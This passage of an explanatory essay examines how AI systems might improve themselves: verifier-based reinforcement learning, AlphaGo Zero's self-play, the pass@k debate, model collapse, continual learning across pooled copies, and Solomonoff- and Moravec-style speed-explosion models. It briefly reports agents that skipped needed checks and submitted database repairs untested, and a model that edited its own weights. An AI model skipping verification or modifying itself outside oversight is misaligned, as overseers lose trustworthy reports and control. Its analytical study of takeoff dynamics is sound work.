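A neural network can practise on a much larger scale. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method for mathematics and programming, which is reinforcement learning in which a program checks each attempt. The program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the code against tests, and marks the attempt 1 or 0. After training on these marks, the model writes the next set of attempts, and the loop repeats.

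In *STaR*, an early example of this method, Zelikman and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, explain its answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday life. They then trained it on the explanations that led to correct answers. When it got a question wrong, they told it the answer and asked for an explanation that would lead there. GPT-J answered 72.5 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 60 percent after training on the answers alone. A version of GPT-3 about thirty times as large scored 73 percent.

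Some simple algebra shows why the checker matters. Suppose that it accepts a right attempt with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. Among the accepted attempts,

odds of being right = original odds × t / f

If 40 percent of a model's attempts are right, the odds that an attempt is right are 2 to 3. A checker that accepts 90 percent of right attempts and 20 percent of wrong ones multiplies those odds by 90/20, or 4.5, so 75 percent of the accepted attempts are right. If the model learns to reproduce that mixture, the next two rounds raise the share to 93 and then 98 percent. But if the checker accepts right and wrong attempts equally often, the share stays at 40 percent however many rounds the model trains for, because nothing marks which attempts are right.

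A checker with a blind spot can make a system worse. Suppose 5 percent of the system's attempts contain a persuasive mistake that the checker always accepts, while it accepts only 90 percent of correct attempts. The ratio of persuasive mistakes to correct attempts then grows by 11 percent every round. The mistakes start out one eighth as common as correct attempts, but after twenty rounds they are more common.

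A model can sometimes check its own answers, because checking may be easier than solving. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes many divisions, but confirming that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model's accuracy rises when it filters its answers using its own scores, and called this the generation-verification gap. Relative to the room left for improvement, the gap grew with pretraining compute for at least some scoring methods. There was almost no gap on factual questions, since a model that hasn't learned a date can't check it either. When the models trained on their own filtered answers, the gains typically stopped after two or three rounds, and the answers became less varied.

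### AlphaGo Zero's curve

Go has an ideal checker because the rules determine who has won. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights. For each position, its network suggested moves and estimated who would win. Before each move, a search tried 1,600 continuations and usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training then adjusted the network to bring its suggestions closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. The next search therefore started from better suggestions and found even better moves.

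After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A second run used a network twice as deep and lasted forty days, so comparing the two runs mixes the effects of learning and redesign. But the design stayed fixed within the second run. The program passed the Lee Sedol version, rated 3,739 on the Elo scale, after about three days. It matched AlphaGo Master, rated 4,858, after 21 days, and finished at 5,185.

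That is a gain of about 62 points a day between the third day and the 21st, and about 17 a day after that. Every 400 Elo points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so the system's odds against a fixed opponent grew by about 43 percent a day at first and about 10 percent a day later. On this measure, the growth exponent p was below 1. Each improvement helped produce the next, but progress still slowed. The fixed size of the network, a shortage of mistakes left to correct and the limits of Go itself could each have contributed, but the curve alone isn't enough to separate their effects.

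Self-play also leaves weaknesses that don't show up when a program plays itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to exploit KataGo, a later Go program that learned mainly by self-play. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, using odd tactics that human amateurs could copy. KataGo's training games were all scored correctly under the rules, but few of them were games of that kind.

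### Exercises without a teacher

Go supplies an opponent who is always at the right level. A language model needs a supply of suitable problems, because problems that are too easy or too hard teach it nothing. In a common training method, the algorithm makes eight attempts at a problem and compares each with the group's average. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is nothing to compare. For a model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of a mixed result is

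1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 99 percent when p is one half, but only about 8 percent when p is 1 percent or 99 percent. A fixed set of exercises therefore loses its value as the model improves.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model write its own exercises, each made up of a short program, an input and an output. The model then tried to work out one of the three from the other two. A Python interpreter ran the programs to confirm that each exercise worked and to check the answer. The model got no reward for writing exercises it always or never solved, and a larger reward the harder the others were. The average score of a 7-billion-weight coding model rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose by 15 points and its programming score by 5, although it had practised only on programs.

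"Zero" refers only to this stage of training, since pretraining had already exposed the model to vast amounts of human text and code. Still, the gains transferred further than those from most human brain training seem to. The model also got better at writing exercises, so it was learning something about how to learn, at what Wang and colleagues would call the meta level.

*R-Zero* (Huang et al., 2025) removed the interpreter as well. It started with two copies of a model, a challenger that wrote questions and a solver that answered them. The challenger was rewarded most for questions on which the solver's answers agreed about half the time, and the solver trained on its own most frequent answers. Over three rounds, a 4-billion-weight model gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests, most of them in the first round. As the questions got harder, however, the share of most frequent answers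 that were correct fell from 79 to 63 percent. The accuracy of the Python interpreter in *Absolute Zero* does not fall in this way when the programs get harder.

### New abilities or better aim

A model that scores higher after this kind of training may have learned to solve new problems, or may only have become more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. Yue and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures.

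The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. In another experiment, the success rate with one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent during training, while the success rate within 256 attempts kept falling.

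The curves can cross because training concentrates a model's attempts. Suppose a base model has a 1 percent chance per attempt on every problem in a set. Training raises the chance to 60 percent on half of them and lowers it to zero on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 30 percent of the set on average, and the base model solves 1 percent. With 256 attempts, the base model solves about 92 percent and the trained model only 50 percent.

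Yue and colleagues also found that the base model could solve nearly all the competition problems that a trained model solved, and that it gave a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. Six different training algorithms produced similar results. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods find a model's existing abilities more efficiently but add no fundamentally new ones. Several of them also worked on *Absolute Zero*, so it is harder to dismiss them as hostile to self-training.

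One reply is that a model given many attempts may guess some answers correctly. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a problem as solved only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. On that measure, the trained model stayed ahead even with many attempts. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one set. The base model had a valid solution to 24 of 25. They also found that the base model overtook the trained one in programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes every test. The samples they read were small, but guessing is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

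Another reply is that the training was too short and too narrow. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. On some puzzles, the base model failed at every attempt, while the trained model succeeded almost every time. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where it was already strong, the range of solvable problems shrank, as Yue and colleagues would predict.

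Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, ran a cleaner test with invented operations on strings of letters. After a model had learned the single operations, reinforcement learning on combinations of two enabled it to handle longer combinations it had never practised, but training on worked examples of the same two-operation combinations did not. This looks like a new skill, though it consists of putting old ones together.

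Other evidence favours Yue and colleagues. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model with random marks, and its score on a standard test still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct marks. Since random marks carry no information about the answers, the training algorithm seems to have strengthened habits the model already had that happened to work well, such as reasoning in computer code. Models from other families gained little or nothing. A rise in score is therefore weak evidence that a model learned anything from its checker.

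The dispute continued in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* answered yes to the question in the title of Yue and colleagues' paper. A curriculum, which orders problems by difficulty, addresses a weakness of ordinary training. If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem, eight attempts will all fail about 92 percent of the time, and the model then learns nothing from them. Practicing on easier problems first may raise that chance enough for the harder problem to become useful practice.

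Part of the disagreement is about what should count as a new ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would contain a correct solution. A model that gets each step of a twenty-step proof right half the time would complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its reliability to 95 percent per step, it would succeed 36 percent of the time. The model could already do each step before training, but nobody could have used it to find the proof. Greater reliability can therefore amount to a new ability on long tasks, which tests with short answers may miss.

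### Training on unchecked output

Without a checker, a model that trains on its own output tends to get worse. Suppose 1 percent of a model's texts use a certain idea, and its successor trains on 100 of the model's texts chosen at random. There is a 37 percent chance that none of the 100 contains the idea, and if none does, later generations can't recover it from one another. Common ideas survive this sampling much more often than rare ones, so variety shrinks.

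*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes a small language model that got worse as each new generation trained on text written by the one before. Given a passage about medieval church architecture to continue, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When the researchers kept 10 percent of the original human text in every round, the damage was much smaller.

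Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned whether anyone would replace all their training data with each generation, since laboratories can keep their old data and add to it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data each time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate instead, the n-th generation adds only 1/n² as much error as the first. The total error then never exceeds 1.65 times the first generation's, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65. Keeping the old data prevents collapse but doesn't produce progress, because a model can't learn from unchecked text which of its ideas were right.

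Filtered training can also reduce the variety of a model's solutions, as the falling pass@256 scores show. A checker that rewards only correct answers doesn't preserve a rare method if a common one works just as well on the practice problems, even though the rare method may be the only one that works on the next, harder set.

### Can a student surpass its teacher?

In distillation, a student model trains on the output of a stronger teacher. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight model that had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. It beat its base model however many attempts the two were given at each problem, so in this case training did widen the range of problems it could solve. But the new methods came from the teacher, and a student that does no more than imitate its teacher perfectly will stop at the teacher's level.

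A student can outperform its teachers if they make different mistakes. If three teachers each answer 70 percent of questions correctly and make independent mistakes, their majority answer is right 78 percent of the time. *Transcendence* (Zhang et al., 2024) reports a similar effect in chess. A model trained on games by players rated no higher than 1,000 played at about 1,500 when it chose only its most probable moves, because individual players' blunders cancelled out. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 showed no such jump, perhaps because their mistakes were less varied. Averaging removes only the errors that differ between teachers and leaves the ones they share, so repeating it can't produce gains indefinitely.

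A student model may also have abilities that its teacher lacks. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had a model at the level of GPT-2 label examples, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, including the wrong ones. On language tasks, this typically closed about half of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. A training method that favored GPT-4's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80 percent. The labels mostly specified the task. GPT-4 surpassed its teacher because its larger network and better pretraining had already given it the ability.

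A chain of identical models that teach one another may not have that advantage, but it can still improve if each student does something its teacher didn't, such as searching longer or testing its answers, and passes on the results. AlphaGo Zero worked this way, with its own search as the teacher. At the end of training, it had an Elo rating of 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it, so the network still had a much stronger player to learn from.

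### The three questions applied to self-teaching

Gains from self-teaching feed back into further learning, because a better model sometimes solves problems it used to fail, and these become useful exercises. In *Absolute Zero*, the more capable models gained more, with overall gains of 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. But these are three separate models, and a runaway requires one model's gains to speed up over time. When researchers followed a single system through several rounds, its progress usually slowed, as it did for AlphaGo Zero, the solver in *R-Zero* and the self-marking models that Song and colleagues tested.

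Each round of self-teaching can be very short. AlphaGo Zero produced a new candidate network about every six minutes during its three-day run. When a program can check the results, more chips allow a system to generate and mark more attempts at once. But Chollet's point about the environment applies in full if attempts can be tested only through a clinical trial or a harvest, because the model has to wait for the result.

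How far a system can get by teaching itself depends on the network's capacity, which answers its attempts can reach, and how those answers are checked. In Go, the limit was far above any human player. It may also be high in mathematics and programming, because proof checkers and test programs can mark answers that no person has found. No comparable check exists for research plans, whose value may take years to become clear. A model that practised writing them would have only its own ratings, or another model's, to judge whether they were getting better.

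## What many copies could learn together

Each person has to learn everything for themselves. If 10,000 accountants each need 100 hours to learn a new tax code, they spend a million hours in total, and the people who replace them have to start again. Copies of an AI model can skip most of this work. After one copy has learned the tax code, its owner can give every other copy the changed weights or the saved notes in the time it takes to transfer a file.

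Copies can also learn different things at the same time and pool the results. One copy might spend a month on tax returns and another on hospital bills, and afterwards both could do both jobs. People can share what they know only through speech, writing and demonstration, which fail to convey a good deal of expertise. Customers and colleagues would also correct copies at work, giving them feedback that a system teaching itself lacks.

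### Patel's argument

In continual learning, a system already in use learns from its work and retains what it learns. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* that language models were less useful than their test scores suggested mainly because they lacked this ability. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for his show. They did a mediocre job and never got better, while his human editors improved by noticing small things for themselves. A model might start to make good suggestions after he had rewritten several of its paragraphs, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

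Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending her away at her first mistake and writing instructions for the next student. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions became. He concluded that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

The same reasoning led Patel to expect a great deal from models once they could learn on the job. Copies would work throughout the economy, each learning its job as a person does, and then combine what they had learned. In effect, a single AI would be learning every job in the world. Patel thought such a system might soon become a superintelligence even without further progress in algorithms, and he called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". He gave even odds that by 2032 AIs would learn white-collar work as easily as people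 do.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a similar system on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He said that people don't know how to do most jobs and use continual learning to pick up the ones they need. He imagined releasing something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old", eager but ignorant, which would learn to be a programmer or a doctor by trial and error. This is close to Wang's view of intelligence as the ability to acquire skill. When Patel asked whether many such learners would cause an intelligence explosion, Sutskever predicted rapid economic growth but would not say how rapid, because the world is large and parts of it move slowly.

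Both pictures assume a learner about as good as a person. In a reply to Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that existing training methods already resemble human learning but work less well, because AIs are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each piece of feedback. He estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime and expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. If an AI could learn as much from each experience as the best human learners, with no more computation than a brain uses, the available chips would make it vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt therefore expected real systems to learn less from each experience or to need much more computation. If they need much more computation, Patel's explosion could be slow.

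### Lessons kept as notes

The simplest way to make a lesson last is to save a record of it and put that record in the prompt next time. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared this with updating the weights. They gave a model with 9 billion weights a series of related tasks in each of four settings: fixing bugs in one code library, using one set of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory and repairing queries to one database. They scored each of the 109 tasks before the model could learn from it, so any improvement came from earlier tasks.

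| What the agent carried forward | Average success |
|---|---|
| nothing | 28.8% |
| weights updated by reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| records of past attempts in the prompt | 49.4% |
| both | 51.6% |

The records raised success from 15.6 to 53.2 percent in the simulated laboratory but only from 28.5 to 32.7 percent on the database. Agents with records spent less time looking up things they had already seen. But they also skipped checks they still needed, and increasingly submitted database repairs without running any queries first. Reinforcement learning restored much of the checking. Another method of updating the weights, in which the model imitated a better-informed version of itself, slightly lowered average success when used alone.

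Notes have to fit in a limited part of the prompt. The best policy in these tests saved successful attempts until that part was full and then stopped saving. Discarding the oldest records to make room for new ones did about as well. If each of 10,000 copies wrote a 500-token note every day, the pool would grow by 5 million tokens a day. No agent could reread all of that before every task, so a person or program would have to choose which notes it sees. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) treats this as deciding which tasks should use each stored skill, and measures whether a lesson from one family of tasks does harm in another.

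Notes pass easily from one model to another. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent saved verdicts and corrections from its work and reached 2.6 times the success rate of a baseline that could only look things up in a fixed set of documents. The saved notes also helped other models. This experiment comes closer to Patel's pooling than most, but handing over one agent's notes is much easier than reconciling the notes of thousands. The experiment also doesn't resolve his saxophone objection. Patel found that Claude Code would undo an improvement they had worked out together after condensing the session into a summary, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

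### Lessons written into the weights

Weights can hold skills that are hard to put into words, and they take up no room in the prompt. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method that lets a model decide how to train itself, using two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", a list of statements that follow from the passage. A standard procedure then fine-tunes the model (trains it briefly) on those statements, and the model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that led to the best answers, so the model gets better at writing them.

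A model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly before any training and 33.5 percent after training on the bare passage. Training with its own notes raised this to 39.7 percent, and two rounds of the outer loop raised it to 47.0 percent, slightly above the score with notes written by the much larger GPT-4.1. Further rounds added little. On a few visual puzzles, where a self-edit chose training settings, the outer loop raised the share of successful self-edits from 20 to 72.5 percent. Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles they knew this kind of training could solve, and training with settings chosen by people solved all of them.

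SEAL improves the way a model learns, but within narrow limits. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes the scaffold, but SEAL allows only training data and a few settings. SEAL is also slow. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, so a round of 50 passages with five self-edits each would take two to three hours if the tests ran one after another.

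Forgetting is a more serious obstacle. When Zweiger and colleagues trained a model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. A tiny network shows why. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 0. Lesson A is to output 2 when both inputs are 1, and lesson B is to output 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Training on A moves both weights to 1. Training on B then changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The network now gets B right but outputs 4 on A. Weights of 3 and −1 would satisfy both lessons, and training on the two together finds them.

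Merging separate copies can fail for the same reason. A copy that learns only A ends up with weights 1 and 1, and a copy that learns only B ends up with 3 and 0. Averaging them gives weights of 2 and 0.5. The merged network then outputs 2.5 on A and 2 on B, so it gets both wrong. Adding the copies' weight changes instead gives outputs of 5 on A and 4 on B, which is worse. A large network has more room to keep lessons apart, but it isn't guaranteed to.

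A laboratory can instead pool the experience itself and train one model on all of it. Zweiger and colleagues did this on a small scale with 200 passages. Accuracy was 43.8 percent, compared with 47.0 percent when the model had to absorb only one passage, so the model kept most of the benefit. They suspected that the drop came from the passages interfering with one another. A writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, suggested in another reply to Patel that laboratories would begin this way, adding a training run on new work experience every week and eventually every day.

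Other methods reduce forgetting while the model keeps working. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) stored past episodes and reused them in later training. On their one adversarial task, weight updates carried over better to new situations than records in the prompt did, and the model forgot less. Mirtaheri and colleagues got the opposite ranking in most of their settings, so whether a lesson is better stored in the weights or the prompt probably depends on the task.

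Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains a different remedy, which Google Research described in October 2026. The model periodically stops taking input and "sleeps". It moves recent lessons into dormant parts of the network, so they don't overwrite older ones, and then practises on examples it generates. When it learned several new languages in turn, its performance on the earlier ones hardly dropped, while ordinary fine-tuning caused forgetting. The method builds on an earlier redesign of the network, in which parts update at different speeds, and that redesign made the continual learning possible.

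Optimists and sceptics have disagreed about whether a model could also improve by changing its weights without any training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them and tested the results on itself. Its best edit raised accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. Only two of eight reported sessions produced a clear gain, and three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Nobody appears to have replicated the result.

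### Continual learning in late 2026

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is a direct attempt to measure learning on the job. Professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five linked assignments. In one, an agent works for a team that uses an old processor design. It identifies which later bug fixes affect the team's chip, uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, patches the design, prepares it for a security review and writes warnings for customers. Agents keep their notes and skills from task to task, but their weights stay fixed. Even with a second attempt after feedback, the best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed only 47.67 percent of the 600 assignments and completed all five in 23.3 percent of the tasks.

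These figures are hard to interpret. A submission passes only if it meets every criterion, and an agent that met each of 25 criteria with 97 percent probability would fail more than half the time. An agent that fails one assignment also loses the rest of the series. An agent with a constant 75 percent chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass about 46 percent of all assignments and complete about 24 percent of the tasks. The best system's totals are close to that, so they don't show whether its earlier work helped with later assignments. Later assignments are also harder, which could hide some learning.

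Other accounts from the same months are also cautious. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) states that agents cannot yet improve reliably over long deployments, and that repeated fine-tuning takes a lot of computation, risks forgetting and is hard to reverse when something goes wrong. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (December 2026) reports that companies still have to guide their models repeatedly, as they would new employees. Devotion sells a remedy for this problem. Its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, blames how people design and deploy these systems more than any fundamental limit of the architecture.

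Progress on plain facts looks better. Inc. Russia describes Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology that trains models on invented news from the 2030s. With Synapse, one model answered 73.67 percent of questions about those events correctly, compared with 63.32 percent for one of the best earlier methods. Looking up exact figures, such as wind speeds, in a database still worked better. None of these experiments merged the experience of thousands of copies doing different jobs, as Patel's argument requires.

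### The human precedent

Human history is the best evidence that pooled learning can achieve a great deal with a fixed design, since each generation could start from what earlier ones had learned. Hall thought this was the most convincing argument that learning need not have a ceiling. A single person forms long-term memories slowly, has limited room for them, and ages and dies, but the scientific community has none of these limits. Because its members try different ideas, it can also escape mistaken assumptions that one researcher might hold for life.

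Chimpanzees also learn from one another, but they accumulate little knowledge. Hall estimated that there are about 100,000 of them, and that as many humans are born in about eight hours. Neanderthals had brains about 10 percent larger than ours, but by his account their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. He concluded that our ancestors had crossed a mental threshold and acquired a general ability to learn, which would mean that pooling knowledge helps only after a change of design.

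The Neanderthal comparison is weaker than the one with chimpanzees. Hall warned that one of his main sources on Neanderthals was out of date, and small, scattered groups might innovate slowly even with excellent brains. Hanson's account of culture still requires a difference in the brain, though only a modest one.

Whether language models have crossed such a threshold is uncertain. An agent that nearly doubles its success rate by reading records of its past work can clearly use accumulated experience. But in human culture, each generation's discoveries made new discoveries possible, and the experiments so far are too short to show agents doing the same. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel found it implausible that a million automated researchers would discover a better way to learn if they lacked the basic learning abilities of a child. *AI 2027* expected the reverse order,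 with very good AI programmers speeding up research until flexible learning arrived. A system can be strong at programming but weak at learning on the job, and they disagree about whether such a system could invent a good learner.

Hall's argument also counts against a sudden takeoff. He thought self-improvement could feed back without limit only once there was a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He expected this to take time, partly because the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. That prediction looks poor now that companies sell agents that write software. Copying would also remove some of the delay, since an owner with enough chips could turn one AI scientist into thousands overnight. But the copies would begin with the same assumptions and blind spots. Hall's community succeeds because its members differ, so identical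 copies might get stuck much as one stubborn scientist does.

### A gain that comes once

Suppose that a worker's error rate falls as experience to the power −0.3. The value is only illustrative. If 10,000 copies each work for a day and pool everything, they have 10,000 days of experience, and their error rate is lower than a single copy's by a factor of

10,000^0.3 ≈ 16

A single copy would need more than 27 years to match what the copies do together in that one day. The table starts with a copy that gets 40 percent of cases wrong after its first day.

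| Time at work | One copy alone | 10,000 copies pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 40% | 2.5% |
| 10 days | 20% | 1.3% |
| 100 days | 10% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 days | 5% | 0.3% |

The pool starts far ahead, but afterwards both error rates halve each time experience grows tenfold, so the pool's advantage stays at a factor of 16. To gain another factor of 16 without waiting, the owner would need 100 million copies.

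Even the first gain may be smaller. If 99 percent of what the copies see is the same, the pool holds only about 100 times as much useful experience as one copy, and the error rate falls by a factor of 4. If the copies work in 1,000 different occupations, with ten in each and no overlap between occupations, the error rate in each occupation falls by only half. The combined system would know 1,000 jobs, which no person does. Patel's superintelligence would get much of its power from this breadth.

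### What could make the gain repeat

The copies' earnings could pay for more copies. If each copy earns enough to buy one more every year, the number of copies doubles annually. In the long run, total experience also doubles annually, and the error rate falls by about 19 percent a year, so the pace of improvement stays constant.

It would speed up if better copies earned more. Let N be the number of copies and E their pooled experience. Suppose that halving the error rate doubles what a copy earns, so earnings per copy rise as E^0.3, and that all the money buys more copies. Then

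growth of experience = N

growth of copies = c × N × E^0.3

where c is a constant. Each unit of new experience comes with c × E^0.3 new copies, so N eventually grows in proportion to E^1.3. Experience therefore follows the growth equation with a growth exponent of 1.3, so its growth accelerates.

This result depends on generous assumptions. As more copies compete for the same work, each will probably earn less. If every doubling of their number cuts earnings per copy by about 19 percent or more, the acceleration disappears. Once errors are rare, halving the error rate also no longer doubles a worker's value, since few customers would pay twice as much for one mistake in 2,000 tax returns instead of one in 1,000. The calculation also assumes that chips stay available at a constant price. Sutskever's point about slow parts of the world applies too, because customers need time to find work for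 new copies.

The copies could also learn something that improves learning itself. *Continual Learning Exam* counts only lasting changes of this kind as recursive self-improvement. In the example, such a change might raise the power in the learning curve from 0.3 to 0.4. Pooling 10,000 copies would then cut errors by a factor of about 40 instead of 16, and later lessons would also help more. Most jobs, such as preparing tax returns, teach little about how to improve learning, but a copy that spends a year running training experiments might find a better way to train all the others.

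## What faster and more plentiful hardware could contribute

Running more copies of an AI requires buying or renting more chips. The calculation for pooled learning relied on chips staying available at a constant price, but AIs might change that price by designing better chips or helping to build more of them. Since the AIs run on these chips, each improvement could speed up work on the next.

### Solomonoff's speed explosion

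Without its gains in intelligence, Chalmers's example of machines that design faster successors is a pure speed explosion. AI designers double the speed of chips in two years and then work twice as fast on the new ones, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Ord and Chalmers both trace this argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, but the wording with the shrinking periods comes from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky that Chalmers quotes. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Solomonoff modelled a slightly different process, in which the population of artificial computer scientists grows while the price of the computers they run on falls.

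Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and m the amount spent on machines each year. Then

growth of c = m × x

percentage growth of x = 0.173 × c

Cheaper computing adds researchers faster, and more researchers make computing cheaper faster. The constant 0.173 makes the price of computing halve every four years when people do all the work, which was Solomonoff's estimate for his own time. Once machines have doubled the size of the community, the price halves every two years. Combining the two equations gives

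growth of c = 0.087 × (c² − 1) + m

When c is large, the squared term dominates, so this behaves like the growth equation with p at 2, far above the threshold.

If m is 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community, and the model reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the money, it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, a little over 21. Less money delays the explosion in this model but doesn't prevent it.

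Solomonoff thought the infinity meant his equations would break down before that date, but he still expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case. He recognized that his critical assumption was that the price of computing would keep falling. It had done so only because radically new technologies arrived, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. His only basis for expecting more such technologies was "a faith based on performance of the past".

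Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's version on a mailing list in 1996. He wrote that computer power is not the same as intelligence, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that chips would keep doubling every two years of the designers' own time. Yudkowsky agreed in 1998 that the scenario was not plausible as it stood, and said he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback.

### Moravec's weaker condition

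Chips don't have to double in speed with every generation for the total time to stay finite. By Ord's account, the roboticist Hans Moravec first noticed that it is enough if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first. The gains then shrink from one generation to the next, from fourfold to 2.25-fold to 1.8-fold. If the first generation takes two years, the total is

2 + 2/4 + 2/9 + 2/16 + … ≈ 3.3 years

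If the nth generation is only n times as fast as the first, the periods shrink too slowly and their total grows without limit. The dividing line between a finite and an infinite total is speed growth only slightly faster than n × log n.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) also models people and computers working side by side. People add to the world's knowledge at a steady rate, computers add to it in proportion to their speed, and each unit of added knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. For a long time, computer speed grows almost exactly along the exponential trend that people would produce alone. If speed doubles every two years at first, it is less than 1 percent above that trend 14 years before the singularity, 58 percent above it about three years before, and ten times the trend three and a half months before. A long record of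 steady progress in chips is therefore weak evidence against a speed explosion.

Moravec doubted his own assumption that every piece of knowledge multiplies speed. A better algorithm and a smaller circuit multiply each other's benefits, but much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete. When he assumed instead that speed rises only in proportion to knowledge, his model produced exponential growth rather than a singularity. The singularity returned when he let the number of computers also rise in proportion to knowledge, so that total computing power grew with the square of knowledge.

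Moravec's later note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), shows how sensitive such models are to the growth exponent. An exponent of 1 + 1/n puts the singularity at time n, so even with an exponent of 1.01, growth reaches infinity after 100 years, given the starting values used earlier.

### A floor of six months

None of these models includes the time a factory needs to produce a new chip. If each generation takes at least six months, however fast the designers think, the first three doublings still take two years, one year and six months, but later ones get no shorter.

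| Time since the start | Chip speed with no floor | Chip speed with a six-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 years | 16 | 8 |
| 4 years | infinite | 16 |
| 5 years | | 64 |
| 10 years | | 65,536 |

With the floor, chip speed settles into doubling every six months. That is still much faster than ordinary progress, in which a doubling every two years would make chips only 32 times as fast in ten years. By the tenth year, however, the designers could do two years of thinking in 16 minutes and would then have to wait six months for the chips.

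The designers could use the wait between chip generations to attempt a larger step. If each generation were four times as fast as the last, speed would double every three months on average, even though new chips still came only twice a year. The minimum wait limits how often chips can improve, while physics and the designers' ingenuity limit how much they improve each time.

### Better chips and more chips

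Solomonoff combined two ways of getting more computing power, though they depend on different industries. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill separate them into two feedback loops in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the first, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML, and existing factories produce better chips. In the second, AI and robots build more factories and more chips.

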